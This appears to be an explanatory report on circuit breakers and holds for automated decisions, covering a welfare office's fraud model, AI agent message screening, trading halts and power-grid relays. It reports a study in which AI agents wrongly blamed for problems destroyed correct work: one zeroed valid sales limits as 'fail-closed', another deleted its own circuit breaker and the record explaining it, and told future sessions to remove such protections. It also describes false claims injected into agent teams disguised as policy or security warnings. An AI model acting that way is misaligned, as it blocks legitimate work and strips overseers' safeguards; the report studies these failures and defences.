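In a June 2025 decision about symbols used by hate groups, the Oversight Board cited a system that Meta created after the cartoon case to detect spikes in wrong removals. The Board asked Meta for the same protection for banned symbols, and found that Meta did not collect detailed enough data on how it enforced those bans. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) says that the existing system already covers symbols in its banks. The system looks for increases in matches between banked content and posts that break no rule, and teams then review the banked item.

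As of 5 June 2026, Meta listed the first cartoon recommendation as complete, though only partly implemented, and the one on time limits as in progress. It planned no further action on error rates. Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell how many wrong removals typically occur before the breaker opens, or how often it opens for an image that belongs in the bank.

### Where to put the breaker

An image bank is a hub, because one wrong entry can lead to the removal of copies of an image across a whole platform. In the welfare office, the equivalent place for a breaker is on the model's outgoing flags. Some evidence also comes from medical AI. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, cites a study, Medsentry, in which agents that shared a pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised teams contained local errors before they spread.

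False trips also do the most harm when the breaker is at a hub. If it holds every flag on an ordinary day, it delays action on 400 fraudulent claims. This is a reason to give the hub a fairly high threshold and to put a second, more sensitive breaker before steps that the office cannot easily undo. The office can restore a payment, but it may be unable to reverse an eviction or recall every copy of a notice sent to another agency. Waiting a day before sending a debt to collectors usually does little harm.

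One sample of 20 flags can serve both breakers. The office holds debt recovery and notices to other agencies if 7 flags are wrong, and holds all flags if 9 are wrong. The 7-flag breaker would trip on about 7% of ordinary days, but it would stop debt recovery and notices on 99% of days with the faulty feed.

### Checks on single messages

A breaker at a hub monitors many decisions together, whereas AgentAsk, a module by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), checks each message as it passes from one AI agent to another. A small language model reads the message and decides whether to let it through or first ask one of the agents a short question. AgentAsk does not halt the work, so it is closer to a request for clarification than to a circuit breaker.

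Lin and colleagues based the design on an analysis of 824 execution logs, in which annotators classified errors in the messages between agents. Corrupted information, such as a wrong fact or unit, made up 36.8% of errors, and missing details made up 29.1%. In another 27.3%, agents used the same name or reference for different things. In the remaining 6.8%, a task was given to an agent without the right skills.

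The researchers added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on five sets of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy rose by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points, depending on the system. The abstract's "up to 4.69%" is the largest gain when GPT-5, a much bigger model, replaced the small model that asks the questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model raised accuracy from 93.26% to 94.86% and increased delay by 8% and cost by 4.9%. GPT-5 reached 95.10% but increased delay by 29% and cost by 34%.

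When Lin and colleagues removed the training penalty for frequent questions, the system asked more of them, but its accuracy on a programming test fell from 83.55% to 81.34% and the added delay rose from 3% to 18%. Like false trips of a breaker, the unnecessary questions seem to have disrupted work that was going well.

These tests measured final answers to benchmark problems, not how far an error spread, so they do not show how well AgentAsk would contain a cascade. Its success also depended on the type of error. A single question was enough in 82.5% of cases where a detail was missing, 75.4% where information was corrupted, and 49.5% where a task was given to the wrong agent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such questions cannot remove errors that originate inside an agent. A question would not help with the welfare office's wage feed either, because the answer would come from the same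 faulty record.

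## Holding, recalling and restarting after a trip

When a breaker opens, wrong flags stop going out. Staff still have to deal with the flags it holds and the ones already sent, and decide when to let flags through again. The standard software routine for restarting was designed for failed calls, and several of its assumptions don't hold when the fault is a wrong decision.

### The software pattern

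Programs often call other programs over a network. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, explains that such a call can hang until a time limit expires. If many callers wait on one unresponsive program, they can run out of critical resources and fail too. Michael Nygard popularised the circuit breaker as a remedy in his book *Release It!* (2007).

The breaker sits between the caller and the program it calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* gives it three states. The names come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means calls can flow.

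- **Closed:** Calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set period, it opens and starts a timer.
- **Open:** Each call gets an immediate error, without reaching the failing program.
- **Half-open:** When the timer expires, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. In an example from an online explainer, *circuit breaker*, three successes close the breaker and one failure reopens it.

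According to Microsoft, the timer gives the system time to fix the problem. An overloaded server may well recover once the calls stop, but stopping the flags will not repair the welfare office's wage feed. If the breaker closed automatically while the feed was still faulty, about 121 flags would go out in the next hour, 71 of them wrong.

The trial requests don't work as a test for a related reason. A software breaker counts a trial as a success if the other program completes the call. The fraud model answers every request, so three trials would close the breaker immediately, even if the answers were wrong.

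The restart rule would work badly even if staff checked the three trial flags by hand. When nothing is broken, 19% of the model's flags are still wrong, so all three would be right only 53% of the time, and nearly half of restarts would fail without a fault. With the faulty feed, all three would still be right 7% of the time.

A refused decision also has different consequences from a refused call. A program that gets an error can try another supplier or show the user a message, but a claimant whose case is on hold has to wait, and someone has to decide whether the payment continues in the meantime. The software pattern has no step for undoing what happened before the breaker opened, because a failed call usually leaves little to undo.

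### How much to stop

The welfare office can stop one claim, one source, one model or everything.

| What the office stops | When this makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The flag on one claim | A claimant or caseworker has found a single error | Other wrong flags still go out |
| All flags that used one source | The errors found so far share that source | Staff need to know which flags used it |
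| All of the model's flags | Many flags are wrong and nobody knows why | Action on real fraud waits |
| Everything, including payments | Staff can't trust the payment system itself | Every claimant loses money |

When the breaker opens, staff know that many flags are wrong but usually not why. It therefore makes sense to hold all of the model's flags at first, keep paying unflagged claims, and narrow the hold once the cause is clearer.

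The audit sample that tripped the breaker can help staff decide which flags to hold. On the faulty day, a sample of 20 flags contains about 12 wrong ones, and the wage feed caused about 10 of those. If staff compare the 12 with payslips and find the same kind of wage error in 10, they have a good reason to hold only the flags that used the feed.

The welfare office can make a narrow stop easier by separating its work in advance. arc42's *circuit breaker*, an entry in a software architecture reference, describes a related technique called a bulkhead, which gives each dependency its own resources so that one failing service cannot use up the resources that others need. The office could keep a separate queue for flags that depend on wage data.

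Stopping more is not always safer. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents respond when someone or something wrongly casts doubt on their finished work. In one task, GPT-5.6-Sol had correctly set sales limits of 412 for a rug and 260 for a pan, based on a stock count. A note in its own work history later cast doubt on the figures, and the model could not check them against the warehouse system. It eventually set both limits to zero, which blocked most valid sales, and described this as "fail-closed". Another model, Hy3, kept the limits and opened a ticket for the missing check.

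### What happens to held cases

Suppose the office sends out its flags in one batch at the end of the day, after the audit. On the faulty day, the breaker opens before any flag takes effect, and the office holds all 970 flags. It then needs a default rule for the claimants' payments while staff review the cases.

If the office pays everyone, it pays 400 fraudulent claims, and if it suspends everyone, 570 honest claimants lose their income. It could reduce both numbers by suspending only the claims flagged by both the model and the bank-records check from the earlier example. The bank-records check flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones, and its errors are independent of the model's.

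| Default while staff review the cases | Fraudulent claims paid | Honest claimants suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Pay all 970 | 400 | 0 |
| Suspend all 970 | 0 | 570 |
| Suspend only if bank records also point to fraud | 80 | 6 |
| Suspend only if a second check of the same wage record agrees | 80 | 570 |

When the office uses the bank records, it suspends 326 people, about 98% of whom have made fraudulent claims. If it instead uses a second check that repeats the wage error, the result is worse than suspending everyone, because it suspends every honest claimant on the list and still pays 80 fraudulent claims.

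Without an independent check, the choice depends on how bad it is to wrongly suspend an honest claimant compared with paying a fraudulent claim. On the faulty day, paying everyone does less harm if a wrongful suspension is at least 0.7 times as bad as a fraudulent payment (400 divided by 570). But the breaker also trips falsely on ordinary days, holding 400 fraudulent claims and only 95 honest ones. On those days, paying everyone does less harm only if a wrongful suspension is at least 4.2 times as bad.

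The office has to set the default before it knows whether a trip will be false. If the audit breaker opens at 9 wrong flags and the feed fails once a year, about three trips in four are false. The average trip then holds about 210 honest claims, and paying everyone is the better default if a wrong suspension is at least 1.9 times as bad as paying a fraudulent claim. That seems likely for people who depend on the money for rent. The office can also try to recover a wrong payment later, but an evicted family may not get its home back.

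Paying by default gives fraudsters a reason to force a trip. The office can reduce this risk by treating the payments as provisional and still reviewing every held case. It can delay debt recovery and notices to other agencies during the review.

The hold also needs a deadline. At the audit's pace of 20 cases a day, staff would take almost ten weeks to review 970 cases. If payments stop for that long, the hold does much the same damage as the wrong flags would have.

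### Who may reset the breaker

A breaker should open automatically, but people should decide when to close it. The team that runs the fraud model should not make that decision alone, because it will want to clear its backlog. One workable rule is that a member of that team explains the cause of the trip and the repair, and someone outside the team checks the evidence and approves the restart.

AI agents need tighter limits, because a false complaint can lead them to remove a safeguard. Mao and colleagues gave 14 models 365 tasks in which an agent's work was correct, but the agent then read a claim in a message, file or note that the work had caused a later problem. The agent could not access the facts needed to check the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Depending on the model, agents damaged the correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs.

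In one of these tasks, Qwen-3.5-Flash was wrongly blamed for a shipping company's complaint and deleted a circuit breaker it had just built. It also deleted the record explaining why the breaker was there, then wrote a standing instruction for future sessions to remove such protections after similar complaints. Claude Sonnet 5 kept its breaker. It had noticed that the breaker stayed open after three failures and so reduced traffic to the company, which made the accusation implausible.

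An agent should not have permission to edit or reset a breaker that controls its own output. The same applies to the breaker's threshold, the record of why the breaker exists and any standing instructions about it. The agent can request a change, which a person can approve or reject.

Mao and colleagues also tested a gate that held destructive commands until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or a user confirmed the command a second time. With GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written rule to cite such evidence, without a gate, reduced it to 13.2%. A gate that switched on only when the agent seemed to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence reduced it to 10.8%.

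However, every accusation in these tests was false, so a gate that refused every change would have scored perfectly. The results do not show how often a gate would delay a justified correction. This matters for the welfare office, where most complaints about the faulty day's flags could be right.

### Evidence for a restart

The office can test a repair by rescoring the faulty day's 10,000 claims with corrected wage data. If the feed was the only problem, the number of flags should fall from 970 to about 495. Because the claims are the same, a change in caseload cannot explain the drop. The new scores would also remove about 475 held cases from the review queue, nearly all of them honest claims.

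A drop in the number of flags is not enough to show that a repair worked, because a bad repair could remove correct flags. Staff should check a random sample of the remaining flags against payslips or bank records, and check some of the removed flags for fraud that the model now misses.

The office could check a sample of 40 remaining flags and close the breaker if no more than 15 are wrong. A feed that still has the original fault passes this test 0.5% of the time, while a fully repaired feed passes 99.8% of the time.

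A partial repair is harder to detect. If 30% of flags are still wrong, the feed passes about 88% of the time. The office can limit the damage by restarting in stages, sending flags to caseworkers first and keeping debt recovery and notices to other agencies on hold for another week. Staff can combine the daily audits from that week to have a better chance of noticing the remaining errors.

A timer is still useful, as long as it does not close the breaker. It can alert a manager when a hold has lasted a day without a decision, and again at the deadline for reviewing the cases. If staff find no fault and the sample looks normal, they can treat the event as a false trip and restart the same day.

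### Recall

Because the office sent its flags in a batch at the end of the day, none had gone out before the trip and none had to be recalled. If the office instead sends flags continuously and the breaker opens at 600, about 350 wrong flags have already taken effect. If each has four consequences, the office has about 1,400 wrong consequences to find and undo.

The search should start from the bad input. Staff list every decision that used the faulty wage file, then follow the dependency graph to everything that used those decisions. They need a record of which data each decision relied on. Without one, they have to reconstruct the links from dates and message logs.

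Xie and colleagues propose replaying old message logs from teams of AI agents through the software they use to screen live messages. The software breaks each message into separate claims and shows where a false claim entered and which agents took it up, even if the system had no screening at the time. Their experiments measured protection during live runs, so they do not show how completely a replay finds the affected work.

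The search also has to go back to the last wage file that staff have confirmed as sound, which may be well before the day of the trip. The daily audit takes about nine days on average to catch the smaller fault described earlier, which produces 171 wrong flags a day instead of 95. By then the fault has added about 680 wrong flags.

About 250 of the 600 flags sent on the faulty day are correct, so the office should not delete them all. It can mark each one as under review, temporarily restore the payments and decide the cases again with corrected wages.

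The tax and housing offices need to know which entries are under review and, later, which ones were wrong. They should correct the entries, pass the correction to anyone who received a copy, and report back when they finish. The welfare office should keep a list of the replies it has not yet received. The Dutch tax administration would have struggled to pass on corrections, because its logs did not record which data staff had exported.

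If a caseworker's finding relied on returned copies of the wrong flag, it may have changed an entry from "suspected" to "confirmed". If staff correct only the original flag, the confirmed entry can stay in the record and be used again as evidence. The caseworker has to withdraw the finding and decide the case again without those copies.

Even a complete recall leaves some harm behind.

| Effect of a wrong flag | What the office can do | What may remain |
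|---|---|---|
| Suspended payment | Pay the missing money | Late fees, loans, missed meals |
| Debt case | Close it and refund the money | A collector's own record of the debt |
| Entry in another office's file | Ask for a correction | Copies that office passed on |
| Tenancy review | Explain the cause of the missed rent | An eviction that has already happened |

The people affected may know about effects that no system recorded, such as a loan they took out to pay the rent. The office should write to them as well as to the other agencies, and tell them how to claim for such losses.

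### Holding single claims in teams of AI agents

Xie and colleagues tested an automatic way of holding false claims in teams of AI agents. Their software intercepts each message before it reaches the next agent and splits it into factual claims. It then compares each claim with a store of confirmed claims and sorts the claim into one of three groups.

- **Confirmed (green):** The claim follows from what is already in the store, so it passes.
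- **Contradicted (red):** The claim conflicts with the store, so the software blocks the message. It returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- **Uncertain (yellow):** The store neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

The software has three modes for handling uncertain claims. Strict mode verifies all of them, using outside evidence and a language model. Balanced mode verifies only those from hubs, such as agents that summarise or make final decisions. Fast mode passes uncertain claims on with a warning label but does not add them to the confirmed store.

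If verification shows that a claim is false, the software treats it as contradicted. A sender can rewrite a message only a limited number of times, so the message can't go back and forth between the sender and the software forever. After the last allowed rewrite, the software drops any claim that is still contradicted, and it adds a high-risk label to any claim that is still uncertain before passing it on.

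Xie and colleagues use the term "rollback" for returning a message before the next agent reads it. This is therefore a form of hold, and it does not reverse actions that agents have already taken.

The researchers inserted false claims into three frameworks and compared their software with three other defences. With reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces any it flags as unsafe with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks whether one agent is allowed to hand work to another. In the table, "contained" means the false claim did not reach the final product, and "usable" means the team also produced a usable result.

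| Defence | Contained | Contained and usable | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |

The strict mode contained five percentage points more of the attacks than the fast mode but used 2.7 times as many tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and that largely determine its cost. Most of that gain came from checking the hubs, since the balanced mode contained almost as many attacks as the strict mode with about half the tokens.

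AGrail contained most false claims but left only 11% of tasks with a usable, uncontaminated result. Replacing a whole message also removes its correct information, which probably explains much of the difference. The equivalent at the welfare office would be stopping every payment because some flags are wrong.

The averages include a plain version of the attack, which rarely worked on most frameworks even without a defence. For the two disguised versions, one framed as company policy and the other as a security warning, containment averaged about 93% in strict mode and 86% in fast mode. AGrail contained about 69% of these attacks, but only about 1% of tasks had a usable, uncontaminated result.

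The results were weaker on LangGraph. When the false claim looked like company policy, the fast mode contained 58.3% of attacks and the strict mode 85.0%. When it looked like a security warning, all three modes contained 76.7%, so an operator could not have contained more of these attacks by switching to the strict mode, which verifies more.

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict mode to see which mattered. Without blocking, the software still examined every message, but it contained only 3.1% of attacks, compared with 2.2% with no defence. It also used almost five times as many tokens as the undefended system. Without screening and verification, containment was 14.4%, and without the step that splits messages into claims, it was 40.0%.

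The method depends heavily on the store of confirmed claims, because the software checks later claims against it. If the welfare office's faulty wage record were stored as a confirmed fact, the software would block the claimant's correct payslip as a contradiction. In a test on claims labelled by people, the small language model that does the first screening wrongly marked 2.3% of unsupported claims as confirmed, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

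## Trading halts and power-grid relays: when automatic stops helped and when they did harm

Software that screens messages between AI agents has a short record, mostly from laboratory tests. Stock exchanges have had automatic trading halts since 1988, and power grids have disconnected equipment automatically for far longer. Both have been used in real emergencies, several of which investigators have reconstructed second by second.

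### Market thresholds since 1988

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. The Brady report (1988), by a presidential task force, found that the disorder that month had acted as unplanned circuit breakers. It argued for designing coordinated halts in advance rather than relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

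Exchanges have changed the thresholds several times since then. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms, gives the history.

| Rules from | Fall that causes the first halt | Fall that causes the second halt | Fall that always ends the trading day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%), one hour | 400 points (19%), two hours | None |
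| January 1997 | 350 points (5.4%), 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%), one hour | None |
| April 1998 | 10%, up to one hour | 20%, up to two hours | 30% |
| 2012 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20% |

The early rules used thresholds in index points, so a smaller percentage fall could trigger a halt as the market rose. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points was only 4.54%, but it stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. The market reopened at 3:06 p.m. and fell another 200 points in 24 minutes. This triggered a second halt in the last hour of trading, so the market stayed closed until the next day.

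Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that the thresholds were far too low. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that buyers had run out. The second threshold was close to the first, and reaching it would end the day's trading, which may have encouraged people to sell after the reopening.

The welfare office's fixed limit of 600 flags would become outdated in the same way. If the number of claims grew by 22%, an ordinary day would produce about 604 flags and trip the breaker even though nothing was wrong.

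### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

After the 1997 trading halt, the exchanges raised the first threshold for a halt to 10%. The next emergency, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, did not reach it. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the Dow dropped about 9% and then rebounded within minutes. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt, because the rules at the time allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m.

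A much smaller circuit breaker did trip. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, a scholarly article on high-frequency trading, quotes an official account of an automated program that sold about 35,000 of these contracts, worth $1.9 billion, in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

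Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the futures exchange CME, said the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second. CME's software responded by pausing the market for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), an educational institute for the financial industry, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute them. The pause was meant to keep a thin order book from setting off stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a chosen level and so push it down further.

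The futures price began to recover after the pause. CME Group credits its software and notes that share prices kept falling steeply without such a pause. CME has an interest in that explanation, but slides by SEC and CFTC (2010), the stock and futures regulators, also date the rebound from the pause. The explanation is plausible because five seconds is long enough for automated traders to send new buy orders. However, we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without the pause.

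Only the CME breaker tripped, because it measured sudden movement in one market, while the market-wide breaker measured the fall since the previous day's close. The CME breaker's focus on one market also explains why its pause did not protect individual shares. According to the MWCB Working Group, about 14% of securities fell by at least 10% from their 2:40 p.m. price, and some traded at one cent.

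Another stop may have moved the problem elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed or paused trading in a share when its price moved too quickly, but many of the same shares also traded on exchanges with no such rule. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch made matters worse. That explanation is plausible but not established, because the regulators' final report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), did not give the NYSE pauses a dominant role.

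CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes new circuit breakers that the SEC approved that June. They stopped trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, so a seller could no longer avoid the halt by switching exchanges.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's order, the firm was processing 212 small orders from retail customers. In 45 minutes, its software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order.

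Ordinary mistakes caused the failure. Feldman's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the servers. The old code on that server had once included a counter that stopped sending orders when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter and never retested the code. According to the SEC, the software could not detect that orders had been filled, so it kept trading. Knight ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

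Knight had warnings, but they did not trigger a stop. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the system sent 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. Staff then tried to repair the system while it was running by removing the new code from the servers that had it, which activated the old code there too.

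If the loss had built up evenly, stopping after one minute would have limited it to about $10 million. The trip condition would also have been simple. An order for 100 shares should never lead to trades for 200, so a program can detect the error by comparing the two numbers, without judging whether any trade was a good idea.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use Knight to argue that AI developers pay too much attention to preventing failures and too little to preventing failures from taking effect. Their formula for the expected loss from a decision is

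E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the chance of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average size of that harm. The expected loss is the product of these three terms, so halving the chance that a failure causes harm reduces it as much as halving the chance of a failure.

Srivastava and Sah offer a theory but do not test it on data. Their formula assumes that a failure causes no loss if its output never takes effect. That assumption fits Knight, where stopping would have cost very little compared with continuing. It leaves out cases where the stop itself does harm, which matter a great deal on power grids and may matter in markets.

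### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index was down 5% shortly after 1 p.m. It fell another two percentage points within about six minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, it was down 5% twelve minutes after the market opened and 7% about two minutes after the halt ended, so investors could trade for roughly a quarter of an hour that day. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days, and said that its harm had outweighed its benefits.

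One explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell early because they may be unable to sell later, and so push the price to the threshold. China's design gave traders a strong reason to do this, because after the first halt, another fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. The thresholds that US exchanges abandoned after October 1997 were also close together, and reaching the second also ended the day's trading.

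The yuan was weakening that same week, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire. Prices might have fallen quickly even without a breaker, so the speed of the falls does not prove that the breaker accelerated them.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows how a trading halt could push prices down even when every trader behaves sensibly. In its mathematical model, two groups of investors disagree about a company's prospects. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could afford with their own money.

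While the market is open, the optimists can keep their debts under control by selling a few shares at a time as the price falls. They cannot do that during a halt, and a large enough fall could leave them owing more than they own. They therefore have to pay off their loans before the halt by selling shares to the pessimists, so the price when trading stops is whatever the pessimists will pay.

Suppose the optimists value a share at $100 and the pessimists at $90. If the optimists hold 90% of the wealth, the ordinary price might be around $99, but at a halt it would be close to $90. As a halt becomes more likely, buyers take that lower price into account, so the price falls sooner and the threshold becomes easier to reach. The gap between $99 and $90 also explains why, in the model, a breaker raises volatility most when the pessimists hold only a small share of the wealth.

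The model describes a market that closes for the rest of the day, as China's did after a 7% fall. A 15-minute halt leaves much less time for the price to move while investors cannot trade, so it should create less pressure to sell. The model also leaves out software errors and the sudden disappearance of buy orders, such as the one in 2010. It can show how a breaker causes harm but gives little evidence of how often the benefits are larger. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that models in which some traders know more than others produce results more favourable to breakers.

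### The four US halts of March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB) rules of 2012 had their first real use during the market falls at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The MWCB Working Group reports when the halts occurred and how far the market had fallen from the previous day's close.

| Date in 2020 | Trading stopped | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
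| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

Each halt lasted 15 minutes and began when the S&P 500 had fallen 7%. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The index fell further after each reopening but never reached the second threshold, a 13% fall.

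The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm. Price quotes changed less violently soon after trading reopened, and about as many shares traded in the opening and reopening auctions combined as in January's opening auctions. However, exchanges and large trading firms were judging their own system, and they only compared market conditions before and after each halt, so prices might have settled without one.

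*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. It found that volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened just after the markets reopened. But trading volume also rose, with more purchases of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study's overall conclusion is favourable to circuit breakers, though its results are more mixed than those of the exchanges.

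Evidence on the magnet effect is mixed but mostly points away from a strong one. Research by the WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center thought prices appeared to accelerate towards the threshold. It also cited the NYSE's view that on three of the four days prices stayed near the 7% threshold for most of the rest of the day. On 11 March, the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%.

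The MWCB Working Group argued that a magnet effect was unlikely because the index kept falling after the halts, so 7% was not a level at which it tended to settle. This is weak evidence, since the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt. There was also little trading before the halts to examine. Three of them came within six minutes of the opening, including the one on 16 March, which came after one second. Only the 18 March halt followed a long decline, of about two hours.

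These findings are compatible with the model. The US halts lasted 15 minutes and the next threshold was six percentage points away, so traders had less to fear than in China. The MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which would close the US market for the day but has not yet been triggered. A magnet effect is most plausible when people expect a long stop, can act before it begins and know how close it is.

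The halts also exposed a mismatch between the futures and stock-market breakers. E-mini futures could fall no more than 5% overnight, and they hit that limit before three of the four halts. Traders normally use futures prices to judge where shares will open, but with futures stuck 5% down, they could not tell whether shares were about to fall the 7% that triggers a halt. CME later widened the overnight limit to 7% and began reopening futures five minutes before shares after a halt, to give traders a price to guide them.

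CME did not receive the stock exchanges' automatic halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime, and CME cancelled none of them. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts, so equally late trades could be treated differently.

All of these stops depended on the S&P 500 index. Three data centres calculated it separately, but the same company ran all three, and the MWCB Working Group called the index a single point of failure. The company agreed to set up a calculation by an independent organisation. The group still preferred the index to the price of a single traded product, because one large order can distort a single price. In December 2020, the price of a popular fund that tracks the index jumped from about $365 to $378 and fell back in less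 than a second.

### How relays spread a blackout in 2003

A protective relay measures the current and voltage at one place on a power grid and opens a switch if they pass a set limit. This prevents a short circuit or a heavy overload from destroying a line or transformer. But customers still need electricity, so when a line opens, its load moves almost instantly to other lines.

Suppose three equal lines each carry 70 units and can safely carry 100. If one opens, the other two have to carry 105 each. A relay then opens one of them, which leaves 210 units for the last line, so its relay opens it too. Each relay protected its own line, but together they cut off all 210 units. If the operator had disconnected customers using just over 10 units after the first line opened, the other two lines could have carried the rest.

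A sequence like this caused the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The joint US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) found that it began in Ohio. At the utility FirstEnergy, the control-room alarm software stopped working, and nobody noticed. Over the next hour and a half, three major lines sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed. The relays on those lines opened correctly, because electricity was flowing into the trees.

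The load moved to other lines, which became overloaded. At 4:05:57 p.m., a relay opened an important line called Sammis–Star, although it had no short circuit. The relay was of a type that judges the distance to a fault from the ratio

Z = V / I,

where V is the voltage and I is the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z becomes small. A severe overload can do the same. If the voltage falls to 90% of normal and the current rises to 180%, Z falls to half its normal value. A relay set to open at that value would open the line even though the line was intact.

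The blackout then spread across the north-east within about seven minutes. The task force found that the relays had mostly worked as their owners had set them, but nobody had coordinated the settings to prevent a cascade. It also estimated that operators could have avoided the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line opened. That is about 2.4% of the roughly 61,800 megawatts that the blackout eventually cut off.

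The grid still needed the relays, because an overheated transformer can take months to replace, while operators can reconnect an undamaged grid much sooner. Later North American standards require relays on major lines to tolerate heavy overloads without disconnecting the line, which gives operators time to reduce the load.

### Overvoltage in Spain and Portugal in 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first of its kind caused by excessive voltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel's final report (ENTSO-E, 2026), published on 20 March 2026, attributes the blackout to several interacting causes, including oscillations, weak voltage control and the disconnection of generators.

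A generator that disconnects to protect itself from high voltage can raise the voltage for others. Power stations help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering useful energy. When a station disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power. Power lines also carry less electricity, which raises the voltage further and makes the next generator more likely to disconnect.

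The first generators disconnected at 12:32 p.m., and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* and a companion article, both in the trade publication Digital Substation. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, all of the demand on both national grids. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Staff could not realistically have worked out the cause and chosen a response during those 90 seconds.

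On the day of the Iberian blackout, some equipment reacted to local conditions that did not match the wider grid. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* describes data from solar equipment manufacturers. Small solar installations are sensitive to high voltage where they connect, even when the main transmission lines are within their voltage limits, and many disconnected that day. Each disconnection could be correct for the installation and still make the grid less stable.

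Digital Substation lists protection settings among the root causes of the blackout, alongside voltage control and operators' poor view of small generators. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the claim that too much renewable energy caused the collapse. Better voltage control might have prevented the high voltage, and then the disconnections would not have mattered. But once the voltage was rising, automatic stops that protected individual plants helped bring down the system.

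### Applying the record to AI decisions

Stopping one route can push work onto another, in decision systems as well as power grids. Suppose three welfare offices use AI systems, and each has a team that checks 70 suspect cases a day and can handle 100. One team closes its queue because of a software fault, and the system automatically sends its cases to the other two, which now receive 105 a day each. If overload rules then close those queues and forward their cases too, all three teams may soon stop checking.

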